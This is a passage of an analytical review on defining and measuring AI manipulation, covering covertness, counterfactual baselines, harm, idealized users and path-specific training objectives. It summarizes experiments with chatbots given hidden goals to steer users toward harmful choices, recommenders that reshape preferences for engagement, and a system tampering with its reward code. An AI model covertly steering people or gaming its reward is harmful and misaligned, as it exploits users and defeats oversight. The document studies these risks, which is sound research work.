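*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives the most direct philosophical support for treating covertness as part of manipulation. It defines manipulation as hidden influence, in which the manipulator intentionally and covertly affects someone's decision by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. The influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to understand what was affecting them.

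On this account, persuasion and coercion are both open. A persuader offers reasons that the other person can evaluate, while a coercer leaves them only one rational option. Deception is one kind of manipulation, in which the manipulator plants a false belief, but manipulators can also exploit desires, emotions or mental shortcuts without saying anything false. Susser and colleagues think a nutrition label is not manipulative, but that placing healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly is, though perhaps justified.

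The main counterexamples are cases of open manipulation. A teenager who nags a parent for a new phone hides neither the nagging nor its purpose, and people usually notice guilt trips and peer pressure too. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) gives the example of a "roach motel", a service that is easy to join and hard to leave. Its customers are often fully aware of what the company is doing.

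Susser and colleagues reply that most open manipulators probably tried to hide their strategy and failed. Once someone knows about an influence, they can take it into account like any other, so the manipulation has not succeeded. This reply is plausible for a clumsy guilt trip, but less so for the teenager, who had nothing to hide.

*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* also objects on moral grounds to defining manipulation as hidden. Under that definition, exposing manipulation ends it, which suggests that potential victims should learn to spot it, when regulating the people responsible may be more appropriate. A video app could also stop manipulating its users by announcing that it recommends whatever keeps them watching, without changing its recommendations.

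### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

Other philosophers define manipulation by how it affects a person's reasoning, and some say that it bypasses reason. Taken literally, this definition excludes most everyday manipulation and covers little beyond hypnosis and the subliminal adverts of popular imagination. If "bypassing reason" means any non-rational influence, then graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking count as manipulation, and so does even dressing up for a job interview. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) similarly counts influence as manipulative if it deliberately circumvents or degrades someone's capacity to reason. An evaluator who uses this definition still has to decide which emotional appeals do that.

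Others treat manipulation as trickery, which gives someone a faulty belief, desire or emotion. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago does this by making Othello unreasonably suspicious. Philosophers disagree about whether the mental state must actually be faulty or the manipulator must believe it is. The difference matters when a chatbot with a mistaken model of nutrition frightens someone away from a safe food, because the fear is unwarranted but appropriate according to the chatbot's model.

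The pressure account explains what is wrong with nagging, which the trickery account doesn't. It says that a manipulator penalizes refusal, though not severely enough to amount to coercion. For example, a doctor might make clear that they will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and the patient might take it to protect the relationship. Since the pressure account leaves out pure trickery, many philosophers accept either pressure or trickery as sufficient for manipulation. Noggle has more recently tried to unite the two by arguing that both induce mistakes, because trickery produces faulty mental states and pressure gets people to act against their better judgement. Shlomo Cohen instead argues that manipulation has no necessary and sufficient conditions, only features that make a case more or less typical. If Cohen is right, a causal model could measure some of those features, but someone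 would still have to decide how much of each was too much.

Philosophers disagree similarly about whether manipulation requires intent. Marcia Baron argues that recklessness can be enough and that manipulators need not be aware of their own aim. Michael Klenk's account requires only that the influencer disregard whether their method reveals good reasons to the other person. The example recommender meets this condition because its utility depends on whether people watch, not on why. But this is also true when it shows people what they like, so it would be manipulative under both policies if judged by its objective alone.

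### A definition for language agents

Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, combine these accounts in a definition for AI systems that act only by producing text. A system's communication is manipulative if a person registers it and responds in a way that

- benefits the system, and
- results from at least one of three causes: the communication bypassed their rational deliberation, they adopted a faulty mental state, or they face a cost from the system for not doing what it says.

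A benefit can be a higher reward or a lower loss in training, or progress towards whatever objective the system appears to pursue in unfamiliar situations. Requiring a benefit separates manipulation from error. If a chatbot frightens someone by mistake and gains nothing from their response, it has not manipulated them.

The definition does not require intent, which Kenton and colleagues consider difficult to attribute to AI systems. It would therefore cover a system that gets its reward through people's faulty beliefs, whether or not those beliefs were its reason for acting. However, like the tests for incentive and intent, it leaves out harmful side effects that do not contribute to the system's reward, such as the hostility towards strangers in the earlier example.

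Their definition of deception, adapted from research on animal signals, has a similar structure. A person is deceived when they respond to a signal in a way that benefits the sender and would be appropriate if some claim were true, but the claim is false. Withholding a signal can count as deception, as can a white lie that helps the person who hears it. A guilt trip can be manipulative without being deceptive if the person has no false beliefs but the guilt is excessive.

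Kenton and colleagues concede that their definition of manipulation may be too broad. It includes graphic warnings about smoking, and possibly jokes and stories that briefly mislead their audience. They prefer to know about all such behaviour and decide afterwards whether to prevent it. That is reasonable for a first screening, but a positive result is then little help in judging whether the influence was acceptable.

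### Covertness as a counterfactual

The philosopher Alan Strudler comes close to a causal definition of covertness when he describes manipulation as changing someone's behaviour through events that have the desired effect "only because the person is unaware" of them. One can turn this into a counterfactual by asking what the person would do if they knew about the events. The following construction illustrates what such a definition would involve, but it has not been published.

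1. *Add what the person knows.* Let K be the person's knowledge of how the system is trying to influence them, and draw an arrow from K to their response, H. If the system can hide or reveal its methods, draw an arrow from its decision D to K as well.
2. *Find the actual response.* In setting *e*, the system makes decision *d* and the person responds with H(*e*).
3. *Inform the person.* Keep the decision at *d*, set K to "informed", and calculate the new response, $H_{d,\,K=\text{informed}}(e)$.
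4. *Compare them.* If the two responses differ, the person's actual response depended on their ignorance.

An analyst would apply this only to responses that the system intends. The result is the share of those responses that depend on the person's ignorance. This differs slightly from covertness in Carroll and colleagues' sense, which is about how little the person knows, regardless of what they would do with the information. Someone following a map app may not know why it chose a particular road, but would probably still take that road if they knew.

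For the example recommender, suppose an informed user learns that the app shows addictive content because people watch it whatever their taste. The original model doesn't include this knowledge, so the modeller has to decide how it would change what people do:

| How informed users respond to addictive content | Share of viewings that depended on ignorance |
|---|---|
| They always refuse it | 100% |
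| They refuse it only in an unreceptive mood | 10% |
| They always watch it | 0% |

Under the policy of matching content to taste, an informed comedy lover knows that the app shows them comedies because they like comedies, and that it earns a reward when they watch. They would probably watch anyway, so the share would be 0%. If either of the first two rows is correct, this test separates the addictive policy from the matching one, which the intention test could do only with a carefully chosen reference policy.

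If the last row is correct, the test finds no difference between the policies. But that row could describe people who watch compulsively and can't stop even when they know what the app is doing. The test therefore misses this kind of open manipulation, as do other definitions based on hidden influence.

The test also has false positives. A joke may fail if the listener knows the punchline, and a plot twist depends on the audience not expecting it. Or suppose a financial adviser recommends a suitable pension and earns a commission. A client who learned of the commission might become too suspicious and reject good advice, but that wouldn't show that the adviser's original argument was manipulative.

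### Evidence from informing people

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, ran an experiment that resembles this intervention. They asked 488 people in the United States to seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective, such as steering someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. After the chatbot's third reply, 238 of the participants saw a notice that it could be manipulative. From then on, the interface labelled manipulative replies for these participants and let them open explanations of the tactics and hidden incentives behind the replies.

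Before and after the conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how true they thought a relevant statement was. Those who saw no disclosures moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's objective, while those who saw them moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. This is good evidence that disclosure can protect people, but weaker evidence that 78% of the influence depended on ignorance, for two reasons.

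First, the counterfactual test keeps the system's decision fixed, but this chatbot adapted to each participant. It was told to back off when people resisted, so informed participants may have received gentler messages. Some of the difference between informed and uninformed participants could therefore come from what the chatbot said later, not from what they knew. To separate these effects, an experimenter would need to show both groups the same messages, but then the conversation would no longer be natural.

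Second, the disclosures went beyond neutral facts by explaining how a tactic might be influencing the reader and describing what a healthier assistant would have done. Such warnings might also have made people resist an honest adviser. The experiment can't show whether they would have, because every participant talked to the manipulative chatbot. To find out whether disclosure distinguishes manipulation from persuasion, an experimenter would also need to test an honest chatbot with equally prominent notices about its aims.

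Disclosure can also fail or backfire. According to earlier research that Smith and colleagues cite, it can lead people to give biased advice too much weight or to feel more pressure to follow advice they distrust. People can also recognize manipulation without changing their behaviour. In Smith and colleagues' own experiment, the disclosures reduced trust in the chatbot's intentions by 0.84 standard deviations, but reduced people's plans to act on its advice by only 0.52.

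#### Deciding what the informed person knows

Anyone who uses the test has to decide how much to tell the person. A user could learn that software chose a video, that it chose the video to keep them watching, or that they would otherwise have turned the app off. They could respond differently to each disclosure. Susser and colleagues' definition requires a similar decision, because whether someone could "easily" discover an influence depends on how hard they try and what they already understand.

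The modeller must also decide how well the person reasons. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if told that 90% survive than if told that 10% die. A perfect reasoner would treat the two statements as equivalent, so the surgeon's wording would make no difference. A real patient might still respond to the wording after learning about this effect, or might overcorrect and refuse an operation they need. If the modeller compares the patient with a perfect reasoner, any decision that the wording changed depended on a weakness in reasoning. If the modeller instead compares the patient with the same patient after a brief explanation of the effect, the verdict depends on how that patient would react. The definition of covertness doesn't determine which comparison is right.

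It can even be hard to establish what there is to disclose. Smith and colleagues programmed their chatbot to choose a tactic before writing each reply, and the interface used that plan. When two of the researchers instead labelled 100 replies independently, they agreed only moderately, scoring 0.35 to 0.49 on a standard measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model's classifications matched the researchers' labels little better than chance, with scores from 0.01 to 0.11. If nobody can read a system's plan, people may disagree about what an informed user ought to know.

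### Deliberate concealment

Leturc and Bonnet (2020), in *A Deliberate BIAT Logic for Modeling Manipulations*, formalize hidden influence without a causal model. They use modal logic, which can represent what agents know, believe and bring about. In their definition, a manipulator deliberately gets a victim to do something while deliberately making sure that the victim doesn't know this. One version, slightly simplified, is

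$$E^d_i(E_j\varphi \wedge \neg K_j E^d_i E_j\varphi)$$

Here $E_j\varphi$ means that the victim *j* brings about φ, such as the purchase of a product. $E^d_i$ means that the manipulator *i* deliberately brings about what follows, and $K_j$ means that the victim knows what follows. Other versions cover preventing an action, or making sure that the victim doesn't believe the influence exists.

One example is an online seller who builds a customer's trust in order to sell a product. The customer can't distinguish this from a situation in which they trust the seller and buy the product without any deliberate influence, so they don't know that the seller influenced them. Because the seller also deliberately keeps the customer unaware, this is manipulation.

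Under the logic, a customer who would have bought the product even if they had found out still counts as manipulated, whereas under the counterfactual test their ignorance made no difference. The logic is stricter about concealment, since a seller who benefits from a customer's ignorance but does nothing to maintain it doesn't count as manipulative.

The formula for coercion replaces the victim's ignorance with knowledge. The coercer deliberately gets someone to act deliberately and makes sure they know about the influence. This fits an armed robber, but the formula includes neither threats nor the loss of acceptable options. In another version of the online sale, the customer doesn't trust the seller and knows that the seller intended to make them buy, but buys anyway. Leturc and Bonnet classify this as coercion, although nobody threatened the customer. An adviser who openly gets someone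 to see a doctor could meet the same condition. Separating persuasion from coercion therefore requires some account of the person's options as well as their knowledge of the influence.

Applying the intention test to K lets a causal model represent deliberate concealment. Suppose the recommender labels addictive content "chosen for your taste". The label keeps users unaware of the system's strategy, so they watch and the system earns 1.0. Without the label, they would work out the strategy and refuse, and the system would earn 0. If users were guaranteed to remain unaware, the system would earn 1.0 without the label too, so it intends their ignorance relative to the unlabelled policy. If users would not have worked out the strategy even without the label, the label makes no difference, and the system benefits from their ignorance without intending it.

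## Choosing the counterfactual human

The tests for intention and covertness compare what a person did with what they would have done in other circumstances, such as under another policy or with more information. An analyst could also compare the person with how they were before using the system, how they would have been without it, or how they would respond without some weakness. The choice of comparison can determine whether an influence counts as manipulation or as harmless.

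### The person before using the system

The easiest comparison is between a person now and the same person before they used the system, since surveys before and after can measure the change. But Carroll, Chan and colleagues object to treating every significant change as harmful. People change without anyone manipulating them, and many changes are good. For example, a news app that keeps its readers informed changes their beliefs every day.

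In the running example, this comparison errs in the other direction. The system can't change whether a user prefers comedy or drama, so their taste is the same before and after. By this comparison, there is nothing wrong with showing everyone addictive content, even though 10% of users watch it when they would have refused a show that matched their taste.

An analyst could instead use the person's earlier preferences to judge what the system does later. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes two cases where this goes wrong. In the first, a therapy chatbot judges its advice by what its client, Charlie, wanted at the start. If Charlie at first endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot would encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

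The second case, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, concerns a man named Derek whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, but who would hate it if he became one. An assistant that served this ambition would push him into a life that made him unhappy, and would change his preferences. So judging a system by someone's earlier preferences doesn't even guarantee that it will leave those preferences unchanged.

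### The person without the system

Since people change anyway, Carroll, Foote and colleagues define influence by comparison with how someone would have changed in the system's absence. Let $θ_t$ be the person's state of mind at step *t*, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. A policy π influences them if

$$P(θ_1, \dots, θ_n \mid π) \neq P(θ_1, \dots, θ_n \mid π_{noop})$$

where $π_{noop}$ is a policy of doing nothing. In principle, an experimenter could estimate both sides by giving the system to a random half of a group and withholding it from the rest.

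The experimenter would still have to decide what the second half gets instead. For a recommender, Carroll, Chan and colleagues list several possibilities: random posts, posts in order of date, a competitor's recommender, or no platform at all. The running example shows how much this matters. The table gives the share of viewings that would not have happened if something else had replaced the system's policy:

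| What replaces the policy | Addictive content for everyone | Matching content for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing to watch | 100% | 100% |
| A random choice among comedy, drama and addictive content | 36.7% | 33.3% |
| Matching content for everyone | 10% | 0% |

The first two comparisons barely distinguish between the policies, if at all. The random recommender is a particularly poor stand-in for having no recommender, because it shows addictive content a third of the time.

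Even a clear baseline can be a bad standard. Suppose someone's friends are drawing them into political extremism, and a recommender slows this down. By the definition above, this recommender influences them, while one that had no effect on the process would not. Carroll, Chan and colleagues raise the same difficulty when they ask what to conclude if users would have become more polarized on their own.

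#### Estimating natural shifts in a simulation

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to calculate how far a recommender shifts people's preferences from where they would otherwise have gone. Their ideal comparison was with an "omniscient" user who could access and process all content and fully control how their own preferences developed. Nobody can collect data from such users, so the researchers used a recommender that picks content at random as the baseline. They called the preference changes under this random recommender *natural preference shifts*.

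They tested the idea on simulated users, whose preferences were points on a circle. At each step, the recommender offered a selection and the user picked an item, usually one they valued highly. The user's preferences then drifted towards ones the user expected the recommender to satisfy. Users with preferences in two regions of the circle chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving users' preferences there.

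To measure the shifts, the researchers scored the items users picked against three sets of preferences: those the users had at the time, those they had initially, and those they would have had under random recommendations. A higher score means the items suit those preferences better.

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
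| Maximizes long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Maximizes all three scores over the long term | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that maximized long-term engagement did so by changing its users' preferences. Users valued what they picked, but on balance they would have disliked it under their natural preferences. Training on all three scores prevented most of this but reduced engagement by about 30%.

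These scores use the simulated users' true preferences, which a real company could not observe. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues therefore also trained a model to infer preferences from what users had seen and picked, using 7,500 histories of ten steps each. For the recommender that maximized long-term engagement, this model estimated a score of 2.05 by natural preferences, when the true score was −1.09. The estimate was still below the 3.88 estimated for the recommender trained on all three scores, so the method ranked the two correctly. But the estimate did not show that users would have disliked what the engagement-maximizing recommender got them to pick.

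The method also requires an assumption about how preferences produce choices, since different preferences can lead to the same choices. The researchers designed the simulation so that the recommender would benefit from changing users' preferences. Real people's preferences also depend on much more than what they expect a recommender to show them. The results are therefore evidence that the calculation can work, but they don't estimate how far real platforms shift people's preferences.

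The random recommender also moved users, towards the region of the circle opposite the one where the engagement-maximizing recommenders pushed them. What counts as "natural" therefore depends on the available content. On a platform where most uploads were extreme, random recommendations would be mostly extreme too, and a recommender that showed moderate posts would appear to interfere with its users' natural development.

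### The person under a different system

Comparing one system with another avoids the question of what "no system" means, and companies can do it by randomly assigning users to different versions. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, ran an experiment of this kind with 233 people and three chatbots, all based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They instructed one, the neutral chatbot, to give unbiased help. The other two had a hidden goal of steering the user towards a particular harmful option, and one of these also had a list of psychological tactics.

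Each participant considered three invented situations, which concerned either purchases or emotional problems such as a conflict with a close friend. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated all four on a 10-point scale, talked to the chatbot for at least ten turns, and rated them again. The table gives the share of cases in which they switched:

| | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
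|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases, to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases, to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems, to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems, to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives different values, 35.8% and 62.3%, for the first two figures in the top row, so the results for emotional problems are safer to use in calculations. For those problems, the hidden goal raised the rate of harmful switches by 29.5 percentage points. Because the researchers assigned people at random, this is good evidence that the hidden goal caused more of them to choose badly, at least in hypothetical situations.

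The experiment doesn't show what any particular person would have decided with the neutral chatbot instead of the manipulative one, because each participant talked to only one chatbot. Everyone who made a harmful switch with the neutral chatbot might also have made one with the manipulative chatbot. In that case, about 30% of the harmful switches in the manipulative group (12.8 out of 42.3) would have happened with the neutral chatbot too. Or the two chatbots might cause harmful switches in entirely different people. Then none of the manipulative group's harmful switches would have happened with the neutral chatbot, and in 12.8% of cases the neutral chatbot would have caused a harmful switch that the manipulative one didn't.

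The result also depends on what the neutral chatbot does. More than a quarter of participants' choices improved after they talked to it, so it wasn't equivalent to having no chatbot. Part of the gap between the groups could therefore come from good advice that the manipulative chatbot withheld, rather than bad advice that it gave. A group that thought about the options for a while without a chatbot would help to separate these two effects. Sabour and colleagues also acknowledge that the neutral chatbot may have had biases, which could explain some of the harmful switches in the neutral group.

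A more persuasive baseline can make a system's influence appear negative. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind paper, reports experiments with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The control group read information cards instead of talking to an AI, but the cards also favoured one side. In the experiments on health supplements, one version of the AI had a hidden goal but no instruction to use manipulative tactics. People who talked to it were less likely than people who read the cards to become more convinced of what they already leaned towards. This doesn't show that the AI made anyone less convinced, because it may also have strengthened people's beliefs, but less often than the cards did.

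### Harm compared with a default

Averages can also hide who is worse off. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) illustrates this with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. The second cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, but the first kills no one, while half of the patients the second kills, or 10% of all patients, would have survived without treatment.

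Richens and colleagues define harm so as to capture this difference. Let V be how good the outcome is by the person's own preferences, and let $\bar{a}$ be a default action, such as giving no treatment. If an agent took action *a* in context *x* and the outcome was *y*, the harm is

$$h = E[\max(0,\ V_{\bar{a}} - V) \mid a, x, y]$$

The expected harm is the average loss relative to the default across the possible versions of the case, with gains counted as zero. The expected benefit is calculated the same way from the gains. The expected benefit minus the expected harm always equals the average effect, which is 0.3 − 0 for the first treatment and 0.4 − 0.1 for the second. A trial that reports only an average effect of 0.3 therefore can't distinguish the two treatments.

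To calculate harm, an analyst needs the causal model. If a trial showed only that 50% of untreated patients and 80% of treated patients recover, the share who die because of the treatment could be anything from 0 to 20%. Sometimes limits like these are enough. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) concerns AI systems that help an expert by suggesting a set of possible answers. Such a system causes harm when the expert would have been right alone but gets the answer wrong with its help. Under certain assumptions, researchers can use existing records to put limits on the average harm. The expert deciding alone is also an unusually clear baseline, because there are often records of how well the expert did without the system.

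#### Choosing the default

The recommender example doesn't specify what is good for the user, so a modeller has to add V to apply the definition. Suppose an evening with a matching show is worth 2 to the user, one with addictive content is worth 1, and one with neither is worth 0. Compared with showing nothing, the addictive policy benefits everyone by 1 and harms nobody. Compared with the matching policy, it harms the 90% of users in a receptive mood, who would have enjoyed a matching show more, and benefits the other 10%, who would have refused the show.

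Richens and colleagues leave the choice of default to whoever applies the definition, and argue that everyday claims about harm usually imply one. If Alice doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs, she hasn't harmed him, because nobody expects her to give him any. But if Alice works in a shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the natural default is that she hands them over, so she harms him by keeping them. Bob ends up without clubs in both cases, but Alice owes them to him only in the second. To choose a default for a recommender, someone therefore has to decide what its users are owed.

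*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) proposes a rival definition of harm that adds a default level of utility to the causal model. According to Richens and colleagues, in the simplest cases this definition counts an action as harmful if the outcome falls below the default and another available action would have led to a better outcome. With a default of 0.5, the addictive policy in the example would harm nobody, and with a default of 1.5 it would harm everyone who would have enjoyed a matching show. Someone still has to set the default by deciding how much utility users are entitled to.

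### An idealized human

Sometimes no real alternative seems to be the right comparison. If every available recommender shows addictive content, comparing them won't reveal whether users watch it for good reasons. An analyst can instead compare the user with a hypothetical person, such as the one in Ward and colleagues' soft intervention, who doesn't find addictive content tempting. When that person replaces the user in the example, the addictive policy earns 0 and the matching policy still earns 0.9.

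The idealized user would refuse addictive content every time a real user watches it, but both watch matching content in exactly the same situations. An analyst could therefore argue that the addictive policy is manipulative because it works only through a weakness.

But suppose another analyst thinks that there is nothing wrong with easy entertainment. In their view, someone who thought carefully about how to spend an evening after work might well decide to watch whatever holds their attention. This idealized human watches addictive content in every mood and still watches matching content only in a receptive one. A third analyst might take a middle position, in which a thoughtful person would accept addictive content only when they weren't in the mood for anything else:

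| Response of the idealized human to addictive content | Addictive policy earns | Matching policy earns | Actual viewings of addictive content that the idealized human would have refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuses it | 0 | 0.9 | 100% |
| Watches it only in an unreceptive mood | 0.1 | 0.9 | 90% |
| Always watches it | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0% |

Across the three rows, the verdict on the addictive policy goes from manipulation in every case to manipulation in none. The causal diagram stays the same, and the system does the same thing to the same people. Its incentive and intentions also stay the same, because the analyst calculates them from how real users respond.

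This problem affects any definition that relies on what people would endorse. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes rational persuasion as honest and rational argument that leads people to "authentically endorse" their new beliefs. Whether someone authentically endorses an evening of addictive videos depends on which of the three idealized humans represents their considered view.

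A hypothetical user can also be idealized in one respect but not in another. Ward and colleagues' user is free of temptation but may know nothing about what else is available, while Carroll, Dragan and colleagues' omniscient user knows about everything but might still find some of it hard to resist. An analyst who wants both qualities has to specify each, and a user who has both may be so unlike the real user that their choices are a poor guide to what is good for the real user.

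#### Facts and judgements in the idealization

Some claims about an idealized human are causal claims that researchers could test. They could check whether people still watch addictive content when they are well rested, when the next video doesn't start automatically, or when they have to choose the evening's viewing in the morning. If most people refused it under these conditions, that would show that tiredness, convenience or immediacy contributes to their viewing.

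No such experiment can show that the morning's choice is the right one. People may plan their evenings too strictly in the morning and know better what they need once they are tired. An analyst can call tiredness a distortion only by judging that decisions made without it have more authority.

What a person "would want on reflection" is partly a matter of fact and partly a value judgement. If the analyst specifies how long the person reflects, what information they have and who talks to them meanwhile, then what they would want is a fact about them, although it may be hard to discover. Choosing those conditions is a value judgement, and different conditions may produce different idealized humans.

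Carroll, Foote and colleagues show that mathematics can't settle such judgements. In one of their examples, a recommender can show Bob conspiracy videos, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Each video has a value of −100 under his original preferences and +100 under his new ones. If the system shows him three videos in a row, their total value is −300 under his original preferences and +300 under his new ones. If he judges each video by the preferences he has when it starts, the total is +100, because he still has his original preferences only when the first video starts.

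Most people would probably side with the original Bob. But suppose the videos were exercise classes that he dreads now and would come to love. The numbers could be the same, yet many people would side with the later Bob. They would judge the two cases differently because of what they think of conspiracy theories and exercise, neither of which appears in the formal model. A modeller could add variables for whether Bob's new beliefs are true or his health improves, but would still have to decide how much truth and health matter compared with what he wants.

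Richens and colleagues find the same problem with harm. In one story, a thief steals $1 from a man, which prevents another thief from stealing $2. In another, someone shoots a captive to spare him from being tortured to death. The stories have equivalent causal models, yet only the first thief seems to harm his victim. To get both answers, Richens and colleagues exclude the effect on the other attacker in the first story and include it in the second. The analyst has to know which treatment fits the case.

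Carroll, Foote and colleagues also compare eight ways of deciding which preferences a system should serve. These include the person's initial preferences, their final ones, those they would have developed naturally, and a privileged set that someone has identified as correct. They find that every option either permits objectionable influence or is so cautious that it would often have the system do nothing.

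### Asking people what influence they want

One reply to these difficulties is to let people choose their own standard. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest asking users about their *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about what they should want or do. A social media company could ask users how much time they would like to spend on its platform next month and take their answers into account in its recommender. In the running example, the analyst would no longer need one idealized human for everybody, and could use the first row of the table for users who said they wanted to avoid addictive content and the last row for those who said they enjoyed it.

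This lets the user make the judgement instead of the analyst, which is an improvement when the question is how someone should spend their own evening. It is less helpful if people's answers change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. She means both requests, and the assistant has to choose which one to follow.

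The system may also have shaped the answer. If someone asked Bob about his viewing after his conversion, he would say he wanted more conspiracy videos. A company could reduce this problem by asking people before they start using its product. But their answers would then reflect what they knew at the time, and their earlier preferences could limit them later, as happened to Charlie. Carroll, Chan and colleagues add that platforms have a financial interest in ignoring some of these preferences, and that respecting other preferences might be unethical.

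### Asking for approval afterwards

A system could instead ask people whether they approve of a change once it has happened. This works well for learning, since people may be glad to have been taught something they would never have asked for. But it also gives the system an incentive to influence the person who gives approval. In another version of Alice's story, the assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging better habits. She keeps eating badly and is truly satisfied with the assistant, although her earlier self would have been horrified.

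The experiment by Sabour and colleagues shows that people's approval can be poor evidence of whether they were manipulated. Before learning about the hidden goals, most participants considered the manipulative chatbots helpful. Among participants considering emotional problems, 86.4% found the chatbot with only a hidden goal helpful, compared with 87.1% for the neutral one. For purchases, the figures were 86.8% and 97.5%. Asking again after explaining the hidden goal would be a better test, though disclosure can also put people off good advice.

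An analyst could avoid choosing between the earlier and the later person by requiring approval from every version of the person. Carroll, Foote and colleagues call a policy *unambiguously desirable* if all the preferences the person could come to have favour it at least as much as doing nothing. This standard rules out showing Bob the conspiracy videos, because his original preferences favour doing nothing. With the same numbers, it would also rule out the exercise classes.

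### Modelling limited reasoning explicitly

Another reply is to put the person's limitations into the causal model, so an analyst can change them one at a time. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) extends SCIMs for this purpose. Its *structural causal decision models* add explicit constraints on what an agent can choose and allow inputs whose values the modeller hasn't specified. A version that repeats over time can represent how an agent forms memories, how much effort thinking takes, and how the agent's patience varies. Unlike a standard model of decisions under uncertainty, this version doesn't assume that the agent forms beliefs rationally.

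In the recommender example, a modeller could use this framework to replace the fixed function H with a user who makes decisions. This user might remember only the last few evenings, find it tiring to search for something better, and care less about tomorrow when it is late. Suppose a night of addictive content is worth 1 now but makes tomorrow worse by 1.5 because the user is tired. If the user gives tomorrow half the weight of today, watching is worth 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, so they watch. With 90% of the weight, the value falls to 1 − 1.35 = −0.35, and they refuse.

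The idealized human is then the same user with one number changed, rather than an arbitrary function. Researchers could try to estimate that number from choices people make at different times of day. The model would also show which human limitation the system's reward depends on. If more patience changed what people watched but a better memory did not, letting them choose in advance might protect them, while reminding them of past evenings would not.

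The modeller still has to decide which discount factor is right. Someone who gives tomorrow half the weight of today may be making a mistake, or may simply value the present more. The model can be used to calculate the consequences of either view, but not to choose between them. Benthall and Lujan illustrate the framework with economic problems such as how much to save, not with manipulation. The framework currently covers only a single decision-maker, so it can't represent a user and a recommender who each adapt to the other.

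## Training a system so that influencing people earns it nothing

A designer who finds that a system gets more reward by influencing people can change what it is rewarded for. It is hard to remove the reward for influencing people without also removing the reward for serving them.

### Rewarding predicted clicks

Everitt and colleagues suggest a redesign for their recommender of political and apolitical posts. The designers train a separate model of the user's original preferences and reward the recommender for the clicks this model predicts instead of the clicks it gets. Changing the user's opinions no longer affects the reward, so the recommender has no instrumental control incentive on them. It still has an incentive to raise the predicted clicks by finding posts that suit the user's original preferences.

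Suppose a recommender shows a user two posts. The first can be neutral or polarizing, and the second is the same either way. Users click the neutral post 50% of the time and the polarizing one 40% of the time. They click the second post 50% of the time if their opinions haven't changed, but 90% of the time if the first post polarized them.

| First post | Clicks on first post | Clicks on second post, actual user | Clicks on second post, original user | Total, actual user | Total, original user |
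|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Polarizing | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.9 |

A recommender that maximizes actual clicks chooses the polarizing post, because the 0.4 it gains in the second round outweighs the 0.1 it loses in the first, whereas one that maximizes the original user's predicted clicks chooses the neutral post.

This works only if the predictions leave out the effects of earlier posts. A model trained on ordinary browsing histories would learn that people click the second post 90% of the time after a polarizing one, and the polarizing post would again be worth 1.3. Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if a user saw it on its own.

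A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021) pointed out that learning from a single post per user would leave far less useful data and might make the recommendations much worse. A practical system would have to pool clicks from many users, which makes it hard to separate a user's original opinions from those they formed after seeing the posts.

### Path-specific objectives

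*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) turns this redesign into a general method. A path-specific objective excludes any utility that a system gains through chosen causal paths. It is meant to protect *delicate state*, which is any feature of the world that is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action. The main example is a person's political beliefs.

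Designers might be unable to simply reward the right beliefs. There may be no acceptable ranking of political views, or nobody may trust the designers to write one. The law may forbid deliberately influencing other kinds of delicate state, such as the market price of an asset. The delicate state can also be the code that calculates the reward, which a system could change so that the code no longer penalizes the change.

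The method has four steps:

1. *Mark the delicate state, Z.* Everything else counts as ordinary state, which the system may use to earn reward.
2. *Choose a default decision,* $\bar{d}$*, and estimate how Z would develop after it.* Farquhar and colleagues call the result the *natural distribution* of Z.
3. *Recalculate the reward.* For each decision the system considers, set Z to its natural values and let everything else respond to the decision.
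4. *Train the system to maximize the recalculated reward.*

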